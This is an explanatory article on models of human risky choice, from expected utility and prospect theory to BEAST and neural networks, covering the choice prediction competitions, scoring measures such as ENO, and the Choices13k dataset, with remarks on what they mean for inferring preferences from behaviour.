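# How well models of human choice predict behaviour in large datasets, and what this means for learning preferences

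## How choice models are built and scored

A choice model is a function from the options a person faces to the probability that the person picks each one. Economists and psychologists have been building such models for almost three hundred years, mostly using gambles. Gambles are convenient to study because a few numbers, their payoffs and probabilities, describe them completely, and an experimenter can change any of these numbers. The best-known models are expected utility, in which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted sum of its outcomes' utilities, and prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities. Psychologists have also proposed heuristics, which are short rules that avoid most of the arithmetic. Until recently, there was little data for comparing these models. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale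 experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, note that influential papers used a few dozen choice problems. Their analysis used almost 10,000, and the full online dataset, Choices13k, contains about 13,000 pairs of gambles.

These comparisons now have a practical use. A preference learner is a system that infers a person's values from the person's choices, and it cannot start without assuming something about how values turn into choices. If someone turns down a good bet, the person may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds, and the choice alone does not settle which. Large datasets allow a check on the assumption, at least where researchers already know roughly what people are after. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), a paper on predicting human behaviour, gives the reason for checking: a model that cannot explain behaviour when the researcher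 knows the reward will not recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. (Whether good prediction is enough is a separate and harder matter.)

### Valuation and choice rule

Most choice models have two parts. A valuation gives each option a number, and a choice rule turns the numbers into probabilities of choosing each option. People often treat the two parts as one, which causes a lot of confusion.

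The simplest valuation is expected value, the average payoff over many plays:

$$EV(A)=\sum_i p_i\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a payoff of gamble $A$ and $p_i$ its probability. Expected utility puts the person's utility for the payoff in place of the payoff itself:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

If each extra dollar adds less to $u$ than the one before, the person will take a sure 50 dollars over an even chance of 100.

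Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, changed both ingredients of the sum. In cumulative prospect theory the value of a payoff depends on whether it is a gain or a loss:

$$v(x)=x^{\alpha}\ \text{ for } x\ge 0,\qquad v(x)=-\lambda(-x)^{\alpha}\ \text{ for } x<0$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 makes people less sensitive to changes far from zero, and a $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. (The theory allows a separate exponent for losses, but the two median estimates came out equal.) Probabilities then go through a weighting function, which inflates small ones and shrinks moderate and large ones:

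$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The "cumulative" part concerns how the weights attach to outcomes. Put the gains in order from the smallest, $x_1$, to the largest, $x_n$. The decision weight on the $i$-th gain, and the value of a gamble made up of gains, are

$$\pi_i=w(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n),\qquad V(A)=\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i)$$

The weight on a gain is the weighted chance of doing at least that well, minus the weighted chance of doing strictly better. The largest gain gets $w(p_n)$. Losses are weighted the same way, but starting from the worst loss and using their own value of $\gamma$. A mixed gamble is worth the sum of its gain part and its loss part. The original 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, which could rank a gamble above another that was at least as good at every level of payoff.

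Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent, 2.25 for loss aversion, and 0.61 and 0.69 for probability weighting in gains and losses. Other researchers have since borrowed these numbers, although the sample was small and Tversky and Kahneman emphasized the shape of the curves more than the estimates.

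None of this yet says how often a person will choose the better option. For that the usual choice is the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\beta V(A)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\beta V(c)}}$$

The sum runs over all the options $c$, and $\beta$ is a determinism parameter. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the option with the highest value. With two options the rule reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\beta(V(A)-V(B))})$, so only the difference in value matters. The rule is also called softmax, logit and, in games, quantal response.

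Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one justification for the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a person is satisfied with choices whose average reward is within a certain amount of the best available. The Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy of all the choice patterns that fit this description, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond the description itself. Allowing a larger shortfall gives a lower $\beta$. This argument gives a modeller who knows nothing else a reason to adopt the rule, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

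"Boltzmann" names the choice rule, and any valuation can go in its exponent, including expected utility and prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues used the same exponential rule for both. In robotics and AI, though, "Boltzmann-rational" generally means the rule with plain expected reward in the exponent. Evidence against "the Boltzmann model" may therefore be evidence against the valuation, the rule or both, and it takes some reading to find out which.

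### Three for certain, or a chance at four

In a choice between 3 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4, otherwise nothing, the gamble has the higher expected value, at 3.2 against 3. Under cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the sure amount has the higher value. It is worth $3^{0.88}\approx 2.63$, while the gamble is worth about 2.06, because the payoff of 4 has a value of $4^{0.88}\approx 3.39$ and the probability of 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.61.

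| Valuation | Sure 3 | Gamble | Chance of choosing the gamble, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.00 | 3.20 | 55% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.63 | 2.06 | 36% |

Kahneman and Tversky asked people nearly this question in 1979, with payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. If we count the payoffs in thousands, the prospect-theory version predicts 80% when the determinism parameter $\beta$ is about 2.4. The unit matters because, with payoffs counted in single units and $\beta$ kept at 1, both versions predict near-unanimous choices, in opposite directions. No value of $\beta$ brings the expected-value version to 80%, because it ranks the gamble higher and the Boltzmann rule therefore gives the gamble at least half the choices.

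Expected utility can account for this preference, since a power function with an exponent below about 0.78 makes the sure amount the better option. But the 1979 experiment also tested the same amounts with both chances of winning divided by four. When people chose between 4,000 with probability 0.20 and 3,000 with probability 0.25, 65% chose the 4,000. Dividing by four shrinks the difference in expected utility to a quarter but doesn't change its sign, so no single utility function fits both majority choices, with or without Boltzmann noise. The 1992 weighting function does produce the reversal, because it gives the 4,000 gamble a value of about 0.88 and the 3,000 gamble a value of 0.76.

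### A model with no trade-offs

Some models do not divide so neatly. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), for instance, combines expected value with a few mentally sampled outcomes, and many heuristics have no overall valuation at all. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed one in which a person looks at one feature at a time and stops at the first difference that is big enough. For two gambles without losses, each with at most two outcomes, it goes like this:

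1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum. (The person rounds the tenth to a convenient number such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.)
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of those minimum gains. If they differ by 10 percentage points or more, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

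In the 3-or-4 problem, the minimums are 3 and 0. Their difference exceeds the threshold of 0.4, which rounds to 0.5, so the person stops at the first step and takes the sure amount. When the chances are cut to a quarter, both minimums are zero. The probabilities of getting nothing, 0.80 and 0.75, are too close to decide the choice, so the person takes the option with the higher maximum, 4. The heuristic matches the majority choice in both problems with no fitted parameters.

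The heuristic also produces cycles. Amos Tversky used five gambles in 1969, ranging from a 29% chance of 5.00 to a 46% chance of 4.00, with each gamble offering a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance than the one before. Neighbouring gambles differ by less than 10 points in probability, so the heuristic picks the bigger prize, but the first and last differ by 17 points, so it picks the better chance. The majority choices of the participants formed the same cycle. A model that gives every gamble one fixed value cannot produce this cycle, and there are no such values for a preference learner to find in the choices of a person who follows the heuristic.

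The heuristic has a narrow scope because its inventors excluded pairs in which one gamble dominates the other, and "easy" pairs whose expected values are far apart. Within that scope, it predicted the majority choice in all 14 simple problems taken from the 1979 paper and in 87% of 90 problems with five-outcome gambles. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) reports that rival models did about as well, and sometimes better, once researchers estimated their parameters properly, and that the heuristic did poorly on three-outcome gambles. In the paper's own test, people planned a second bet in advance and then decided again after seeing how the first had turned out. An extended version of the heuristic underestimated how much risk they took.

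### How researchers keep score

A model with enough free parameters can fit nearly any set of choices, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the model. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that cumulative prospect theory matched 91% of the majority choices in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data when its parameters were estimated from those data, but 80% and 75% when they came from two other experiments. Researchers usually guard against this with held-out testing, in which they fit a model on some of the choice problems and score it on the rest. Peterson and colleagues fitted on about 9,000 problems, scored on about 1,000 held-out problems, and averaged the scores over 50 runs. Because the held-out problems came from the same experiment as the training problems, this test is easier than a transfer test, in which a model fitted to one dataset predicts another.

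There are several ways to give the mark. The crudest is the share of majority choices predicted, meaning the proportion of problems in which the model puts the more popular option above one half. Mean squared error on choice rates asks for more. For $N$ problems with observed rates $P_j$ and predicted rates $\hat P_j$, it is

$$MSE=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(\hat P_j-P_j)^2$$

Negative log-likelihood goes choice by choice. It sums $-\ln \hat P(\text{the option chosen})$ over all the choices, or averages it, and lower is better.

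The measures can disagree about which model is better. *A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory*, a set of teaching slides, includes a problem from Choices13k in which gamble A pays 8 with probability 0.95 and 37 otherwise, while gamble B loses 31 with probability 0.75 and otherwise wins about 87. The expected values are 9.45 and −1.5, yet 22% of the choices went to B. Expected value with a Boltzmann rule at $\beta=1$ gives B a chance of about 2 in 100,000. This model predicts the majority choice correctly, and its squared error is 0.049, lower than a coin-flip model's 0.077. But its negative log-likelihood is about 2.4 per choice, against 0.69 for the coin flip, because the logarithm heavily penalises a near-zero probability for something that happens fairly often. The priority heuristic, taken literally, does even worse on this measure. It gives a probability of zero to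 the option it predicts people will reject, so a single person choosing that option makes the penalty infinite. Researchers therefore have to add an error rule before they can score the heuristic this way.

In the slides' other problem, A pays 26 with probability 0.95 and loses 1 otherwise, while B pays 23 with probability 0.05 and 21 otherwise. A's expected value is higher by more than 3, but 63% of the choices went to B. Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and $\beta=1$ predicts 74%, a squared error of about 0.012. But only 15 people answered, and their individual rates had a standard deviation of 0.38, so the average has a standard error of about 0.10. Even a model that predicted the true rate exactly would have an expected squared error of about 0.01, so the theory's error on this one problem is hardly distinguishable from sampling error.

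The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given the randomness in people's responses. Without an estimate of it, neither an error of 0.012 nor a theory's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that it attains, means much. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from repeated answers to the same question, or by training a very flexible model and measuring its score. Peterson and colleagues used an unconstrained neural network for this. The network's score shows what is at least achievable, though a better network or more data might improve on it.

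A rate of 63% also describes a group, not any one person. Everyone might lean slightly towards B, or some people might always choose B and others never. In this problem, a clean split between those who always chose B and those who never did would have given a standard deviation of about 0.48 instead of 0.38, so at least some people must have switched between repetitions. A model could predict the group's rate perfectly and still predict individuals poorly, partly because each person's own choices vary. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in different sessions, and the cash values participants gave the same gamble correlated at only 0.55 on average between sessions. Pooling many people's answers smooths out this variation but has a drawback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes for human ratings of AI outputs. When raters differ, a single score fitted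 to all of them is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on how the developer sampled and combined their answers.

### The observation model

A preference learner runs a choice model backwards. The choice model it assumes is its observation model, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour for each candidate set of values. In Bayes' rule this is the likelihood:

$$P(r\mid c)\propto P(c\mid r)\,P(r)$$

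Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, $c$ is the choice the system observed, and $P(r)$ is the probability the system gave $r$ before seeing $c$. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off, fit this scheme with the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the scheme also works with other models of the person, which only change the likelihood function. Reward models trained on pairwise human comparisons usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for training them.

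The choice of likelihood matters even in the 3-or-4 problem. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a person values money in proportion to its amount or in proportion to its square root. The person then takes the sure 3 ten times in a row. If the observation model is expected utility with the Boltzmann rule at $\beta=1$, the probability of the square-root hypothesis rises from 50% to about 84%. Adding only the 1992 probability weights to the observation model brings the final probability to about 45% instead, because the weights account for most of the caution.

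## The choice prediction competitions

For a long time, researchers who proposed a theory of choice usually also picked the problems it had to explain. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory around four departures from expected-value maximisation. Later researchers found many more and explained them by adding assumptions to prospect theory or proposing unrelated models, each of which worked on its own problems. When two effects pulled in opposite directions in a new problem, it was hard to predict which would be stronger. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, recount a complaint by the economist Alvin Roth, who asked researchers to add a toll-free phone number to such papers so that readers could call and ask when the model applied.

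In an open contest, the organisers run an experiment, publish the results, and invite anyone to submit a model that predicts a second experiment, whose results no outsider has seen. Entrants therefore can't adjust their models to the test data. A computer also draws most of the problems at random, so nobody can choose those to favour a particular model. In *A Choice Prediction Competition*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010) also raise the concern that readers may not trust researchers' comparisons of models, suspecting that they are more likely to be written up when they favour the researchers' own.

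### The 2010 contest

The contest published in 2010 consisted of three contests, all about choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. The organisers drew 60 problems for entrants to study and another 60 for the test. About a third of the problems had a rare high payoff, and another third had a rare low payoff.

The contests differed in how people learned about the gambles. One group read a description of each problem and chose once. A second group got no description, but could draw from two virtual decks of cards as often as they liked before choosing once. The third group chose 100 times and learned from the results. In the first experiment, these groups had 20, 40 and 100 students from the Technion in Israel. The organisers collected the test data in May 2008 and did not look at them until the day after the 1 September deadline.

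How people learned about the options greatly affected their choices. In one problem, the gamble paid 16.5 shekels with a probability of 1% and 6.9 otherwise, while the alternative was a sure 7.0, so the expected values were almost equal. The gamble was chosen by 85% of people who read the description but only 25% of those who sampled the decks, and it made up 18% of choices in the repeated condition. People who sampled drew about 13 cards on average. Even if all 13 came from the risky deck, the chance of seeing the 16.5 was only about one in eight.

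Fourteen teams entered. A version of prospect theory with random choice won the description contest. In this version, people respond less to a difference in value when the two payoff distributions are further apart. Models in which people rely on a small sample of outcomes won both experience contests. Prospect theory therefore did well in the setting its inventors designed it for, but the results did not show which model to use for someone who has both a description and some experience.

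### CPC15

Entrants in the 2015 competition, CPC15, had to submit a single model that covered both. People saw a description of two options and chose between them 25 times. They got no feedback on the first five choices, and after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. Some problems hid the probabilities of one option, and some had gambles with many possible outcomes. *Raw data for CPC2015* (2017) contains over 330,000 choices from 446 people.

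The organisers began with 30 problems designed to reproduce 14 known anomalies, ten in choices without feedback and four in choices with it. All 14 appeared, though most were weaker than in the original experiments. In the choice between 3 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4, for example, 42% took the gamble before any feedback, compared with 20% in the 1979 version with payoffs in the thousands. Feedback reversed the majority preference, and 65% took the gamble in the last five of the 25 choices.

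The organisers added 60 randomly drawn problems, built a model called BEAST to fit all 90, and published it as the baseline for entrants to beat. They ran the test experiment, on another 60 problems, in April 2015. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Decisions Under Risk and Ambiguity*, the call for entries by Erev, Ert and Plonsky, set a deadline of 17 May and offered the winners co-authorship of the resulting paper.

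The 25 submissions included three variants of prospect theory, 14 models similar to BEAST and seven that relied mainly on statistical methods. The 12 highest-ranked submissions were all variants of BEAST. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that the winner made a small addition to BEAST and used no machine learning, and that BEAST itself did better than every machine-learning method that did not draw on theory.

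### How BEAST makes a prediction

BEAST simulates a crowd of people who differ from one another. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* presents the model, and *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Create an agent by drawing six properties at random, among them how noisy the agent is, how many outcomes it imagines and how it tends to imagine them. Each property has a uniform distribution that starts at zero, and the modellers fit only the upper ends of these distributions.
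2. Give the agent a best estimate of each option's expected value. If the problem states the probabilities, this is just the expected value.
3. Let the agent imagine a few outcomes of each option, using one of four sampling tools, and average them.
4. Add the difference in expected value, the difference in imagined averages and some random noise. The agent chooses A if the sum is positive.
5. Repeat for 4,000 agents. The share choosing A is the predicted choice rate.

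In symbols, an agent chooses A when

$$[BEV_A-BEV_B]+[ST_A-ST_B]+e>0$$

where $BEV$ is the best estimate, $ST$ is the average from the sampling tool, and $e$ is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. The noise shrinks when one option is at least as good as the other at every level of payoff, since people rarely get such problems wrong.

The sampling tools contain most of the psychological assumptions. The unbiased tool draws outcomes with their stated probabilities. The equal-weighting tool treats all outcomes as equally likely, and the pessimistic tool uses the worst outcome. The sign tool registers only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, so a gain of 3 counts the same as a gain of 4.

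In the 3-or-4 problem, the expected-value difference favours the gamble by 0.2. Suppose an agent imagines one outcome and has noise with a standard deviation of 3.5. (This is the middle of the range, since *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists a fitted upper end of 7.) If the agent imagines the gamble paying 4, it comes out 1 ahead of the sure amount, for a total of 1.2. If the agent imagines 0, the gamble comes out 3 behind, for a total of −2.8. After adding the noise, the agent takes the gamble 63% of the time in the first case and 21% in the second. The tool determines how often each case comes up:

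| Sampling tool | Chance of imagining 4 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 55% |
| Equal weighting | 50% | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 21% |

With the sign tool, an imagined 4 ties with the sure 3, so the agent is close to indifferent, while an imagined 0 favours the sure 3.

Before feedback, a mixture of these tools shifts choices towards the sure 3. Feedback makes agents rely more on the unbiased tool, which favours the gamble in 80% of draws. An agent with hardly any noise who imagines one such draw would take the gamble 80% of the time. The model therefore predicts a shift in the same direction as the observed one, which was from 42% to 65%.

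BEAST predicts all this without a utility function or probability weights. Every agent values money in proportion to its amount, and apparent caution comes from how the agent imagines outcomes.

### CPC18 and the equivalent number of observations

The 2018 competition, CPC18, widened the range of problems so that both options could have up to ten outcomes. The preprint *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition. The full dataset has 694,500 choices by 926 people on 270 problems. These include the 150 problems from CPC15, among them the 14 classic anomalies. Entrants could study 210 problems and had to predict choices in the other 60.

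Entrants had to submit working code by 24 July 2018, and the organisers published the 60 test problems the next day. For each problem, the code had to predict the average choice rate in each of five blocks of five choices, which made 300 predictions in all. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models by the deadline.

The organisers ranked the models by mean squared error. They also reported an equivalent number of observations (ENO), which is easier to interpret than an error of 0.0057. The ENO is the number of people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's behaviour better than the model did.

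The formula follows from the definition. Let $S^2$ be the variance of individual people's choice rates around the true average for the population. If a researcher uses the average of $n$ people to predict one more person, the expected squared error is $S^2+S^2/n$, because the new person deviates from the true average and the average of $n$ people is itself a little off. A model whose prediction differs from the true average by a mean squared amount $D$ has an expected error of $S^2+D$. The two errors are equal when $n=S^2/D$. Nobody observes $D$ directly, but the model's mean squared error against the observed average of $N$ people overstates it by about $S^2/N$. This gives

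$$ENO=\frac{S^2}{MSE-S^2/N}$$

About 120 people faced each test problem. With $N=120$ and $S^2$ at about 0.1125, the formula reproduces the scores that Plonsky and colleagues report. For example, the winner's error of 0.00569 gives an ENO of 23.7. Sampling error, $S^2/N$, accounts for only about 0.0009 of the winner's error, so a better model could have removed most of the winner's error.

The best entry without machine learning came second, with an ENO of 22.7. It was a version of BEAST that weighted the expected value and the imagined outcomes differently depending on whether feedback was available and whether a loss was possible. The only entry without behavioural theory came 16th, with an ENO of 15.2.

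When the organisers resampled the 60 test problems, 14 other entries were not significantly worse than the winner, including one with an ENO of 15.4. Sixty problems are too few to separate models this similar, so the results do not show that adding machine learning works better than adjusting BEAST by hand.

The entry without theory was significantly worse than the winner. But it was a single entry by a single team, with only 210 problems to learn from, and a weak result from one attempt doesn't say much about what machine learning could do with more data. (Peterson and colleagues later collected Choices13k partly to find out.)

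### From BEAST to BEAST-GB

The winning model started from another baseline the organisers had published, called Psychological Forest. A forest here is a collection of decision trees, each of which splits the problems by yes-or-no questions about their features and predicts a choice rate for each group. Psychological Forest averages many such trees, which use 31 features of each problem:

- 14 are the raw description, such as payoffs, probabilities and whether feedback has begun.
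- 4 are simple comparisons that anyone might think of, such as the difference in expected value or in the worst outcome.
- 12 express ideas taken from inside BEAST. One is the probability that A pays more than B minus the probability that B pays more than A. In the 3-or-4 problem, this is 0.6 in the gamble's favour.
- The last is BEAST's own predicted choice rate.

The winners, five researchers who included Bourgin, Peterson and Griffiths, kept the same inputs and changed the learning method to gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each predicting the errors left by the trees so far. They used 978 trees, none more than three questions deep, so each tree made only a small correction. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues call the model BEAST-GB in the version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November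 2025, and also test it on later and larger datasets.

In the 2019 preprint, Plonsky and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they retrained the model without BEAST's prediction, and also when they kept the prediction but removed the ideas that went into it. Given the ideas alone, a good learning algorithm might be able to combine them better than the psychologists had, but with only 210 training problems, this one apparently could not learn how they fit together.

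They then tried the same method on data from an earlier contest about simple two-person games, in which the first player chose whether to let the second player decide both payoffs. For first players, the hybrid's error was 0.00693, lower than the contest winner's 0.00735. For second players, its error was 0.00400, which would have tied for fifth place. For both players, it did better than versions that lacked either the baseline model's prediction or the component ideas.

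BEAST-GB's predictions in CPC18 had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so it is probably best to think of BEAST-GB as BEAST with a learned correction. The correction was useful, since BEAST-GB won with an error of 0.00569, compared with 0.00702 for the organisers' updated version of BEAST. But most of BEAST-GB's predictive accuracy came from the theory already in BEAST.

### Was the comparison with prospect theory fair?

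After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on the kind of choices those theories were designed to explain. They kept only the problems with stated probabilities and only the first five choices in each, before any feedback. They fitted the older models on 182 such problems and tested all the models on 48. They also tried each theory's prediction as an input to a random forest, alongside a description of the problem.

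| Model | Error (MSE) | ENO alone | ENO as forest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, stochastic | 0.0198 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, deterministic | 0.1406 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

(Decision by sampling is a model in which people count how often an option wins simple comparisons with the alternative or with amounts and probabilities they remember.)

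The two lowest scores mostly reflect a missing choice rule. A deterministic model predicts that everyone picks the same option. If 60% do, the model predicts the majority choice correctly but has a squared error of 0.16, while a coin-flip model has an error of 0.01. Adding a Boltzmann rule to prospect theory raised its ENO from 0.97 to 7.24. The priority heuristic never got such a rule, so its 0.57 is not a fair measure of its psychological content. When the forest converts the heuristic's all-or-nothing predictions into rates, the heuristic scores 3.72, which is still the lowest score in the column.

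I think the usual objections to the comparison between BEAST and stochastic prospect theory have some merit. Erev and colleagues designed BEAST after seeing 90 problems from this problem space, while the form of prospect theory dates from 1992. They had also chosen the space to include the anomalies that BEAST was meant to explain. BEAST was fitted to more data too, because its fit included choices made after feedback and 28 problems with hidden probabilities. And BEAST simulates a varied population, whereas the prospect-theory model used one set of parameters for everyone.

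The experiment may also have favoured BEAST because most of the "no-feedback" choices came from people who had already seen the outcomes of many other gambles. Each person worked through 30 problems in random order and got feedback on the last 20 choices in each. In the description condition of the 2010 contest, where people had no such experience, a version of prospect theory won. In their comparison, Plonsky and colleagues used a plain Boltzmann rule rather than the 2010 winner's more elaborate choice rule.

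However, the 48 test problems were new to every model. The extra data on choices after feedback might have hurt BEAST in this comparison, because one set of parameters had to fit choices made both before and after feedback. The prospect-theory parameters were also re-estimated rather than taken from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. The new estimate of loss aversion was 1.14, about half the 1992 value of 2.25. Supporters of prospect theory could also have entered their own best version in CPC15, where none of the three prospect-theory variants reached the top ten.

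BEAST's lead is probably too large for its extra fitting data to explain all of it. But the result comes from Israeli students choosing between small amounts in a particular space of problems, and it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain in a space designed by someone else.

### The case for more contests

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, argue more broadly that reviewers favour papers built on their assumptions, so researchers keep refining familiar theories even when a different starting point would predict better. They illustrate this with a simulated game in which a player chooses between a safe gamble worth 4 points on average and a risky one worth 10, but can win the higher prize only by choosing the same option as the players who review the choice. With three or more players, simulated learners do much worse than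 a player alone. When the rules instead reward whoever scores highest, everyone learns to take the better gamble.

They propose that journals could accept some papers on condition that the authors organise a suitable prediction competition. They cite CPC15 and CPC18 as evidence that this would help, because the best models in both did not use the assumptions of prospect theory.

The game shows that such a trap is possible, not that journals are in one. Entrants to the competitions also conformed a good deal. The organisers gave them all a strong baseline with working code, and adjusting it was the easiest way to score well. In CPC18, all seven entries that combined machine learning with theory used BEAST or a close variant as an input. BEAST's relatives filled the top places, but this is weaker evidence than if many teams had arrived at similar models independently.

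It also isn't clear that BEAST's success supports the psychological explanation that Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan give for it. They suggest that people doubt the stated probabilities and use the description to recall similar situations from the past. But when a problem states the probabilities, the first term in BEAST is the exact expected value calculated from them. The equation would make the same predictions if people fully believed the description and then imagined a few outcomes. Because the competitions score predictions, their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

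### Predicting one person at a time

All these scores are for group averages, but learning preferences usually means learning about one person. CPC18 had a second track for predicting individuals. The organisers picked 30 people at random and hid each one's choices in five problems. Entrants could see how these people had chosen in 25 other problems, and how everyone else had chosen in the hidden ones. They had to predict each person's choice rate in each block of five choices in the hidden problems, which made 750 predictions altogether.

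The simplest baseline predicted that each person would do what the average person did in that block. Its mean squared error was 0.09399, and none of the 12 submissions beat it. The winning entry, at 0.09405, used essentially the same average, computed slightly differently. Another entry, at 0.09415, used a variant of BEAST for people whose earlier choices resembled the variant's predictions, and the average for everyone else.

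Part of this error is unavoidable. If a person is equally likely to choose either option each time, and the choices are independent, the rate over five choices has a variance of 0.05 around one half. Even so, none of the teams predicted measurably better by using a person's own 625 choices on 25 problems than by ignoring who the person was.

*PsychFM* (Rajan and Miyapuram, 2020) later reported an error of 0.068 on individuals from the CPC18 data. It combined BEAST-inspired features with a factorization machine, a method that recommender systems use to predict a person's ratings from other people's. But Rajan and Miyapuram held out their own random selection of problems and predicted each person's average over all 25 choices, which is less noisy than an average over a block of five. The factorization machine alone scored 0.0763 on their test, compared with 0.0963 for the organisers' version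 in the competition, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the easier target. They did not report how well the simple group average predicts that target, so it is unclear whether their model learned anything useful about individuals.

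## Neural networks trained on ten thousand choice problems

A neural network can approximate almost any function from a pair of gambles to a choice rate, so in principle it could learn a good choice model without help from psychologists. The competitions provided too little data for this. CPC15 gave entrants 450 choice rates (90 problems with five blocks of choices each), while an ordinary network of the kind researchers tried has around 100,000 adjustable weights. A network this flexible can overfit, meaning that it reproduces the sampling error in the observed rates along with the real pattern. It then fits the training problems closely but fails on new ones.

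A neural network trained on the plain descriptions of the problems predicted choices in CPC15 far worse than BEAST did. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, by the five researchers who won CPC18, reports a test error of 0.0739 for the network and 0.0099 for BEAST. Other standard methods given the same descriptions did little better than the network, and their lowest error was 0.0552.

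### Pre-training on BEAST's predictions

The five researchers first tried to get around the shortage with artificial data. BEAST can predict a choice rate for any problem, including problems that nobody has ever faced, so it can supply as many training examples as a network needs. The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw about 100,000 new problems with the random procedure that the CPC15 organisers had used, and leave out any that match a real competition problem.
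2. Compute BEAST's predicted choice rate for each one.
3. Train a network to reproduce these predictions.
4. Continue training on the human choices, in steps about a thousandth of the original size, so that the small dataset adjusts the network without erasing what it learned from BEAST.

Bourgin and colleagues call the result a cognitive model prior. Like a prior in Bayesian statistics, it gives the network a reasonable starting guess, which is then adjusted to fit the data. BEAST-GB also builds on BEAST, but researchers first had to turn the theory into a dozen features by hand. The pre-trained network needs only the raw description of a problem, though it is harder to tell which of BEAST's ideas the network still uses.

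On CPC15 the pre-trained network had an error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0088 for the competition's winner and 0.0070 for the best hybrid that other researchers had built since. The same procedure, repeated for CPC18 with 85,000 new problems and the updated version of BEAST, gave an error of 0.0048, compared with the winner's 0.0057. For CPC18, the formula for the equivalent number of observations gives about 24 people for the winner and about 29 for the network.

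The organisers had already published the test choices, so these were not blind tests. Bourgin and colleagues also searched about 20,000 network settings, and they warn that published test sets tend to become unofficial tuning sets. Small test sets are unreliable too, because BEAST's error varied widely when the researchers drew random samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset. They therefore needed many more problems, both to train networks and to measure how good any model was.

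### Collecting Choices13k

The larger dataset was Choices13k. It contains 13,006 problems, according to *choices13k Dataset*, the notes by Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues that accompany the data. The researchers drew these problems at random from the pool they had created for BEAST. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, reports 14,711 participants, all in the United States.

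Each worker faced 20 problems and chose five times in each. After every choice in 16 of the problems, the screen showed what both gambles had paid. The other four problems gave no feedback. The researchers dropped anyone who picked the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials. A problem's choice rate is the share of each person's five choices that went to gamble B, averaged over about 16 people. Bourgin and colleagues count 242,879 judgments. If each is one person's set of five choices, the dataset contains about 1.2 million choices.

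CPC18 had about 120 people on each test problem. Choices13k has far more problems but far fewer people on each, and Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths say in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that nobody yet knows the best trade-off between the two. Averaging over five trials also mixes first impressions with what people learned from feedback. In CPC15, feedback reversed the majority preference in the 3-or-4 problem, so a network trained on these averages predicts something slightly different from what Kahneman and Tversky's one-off questions measured.

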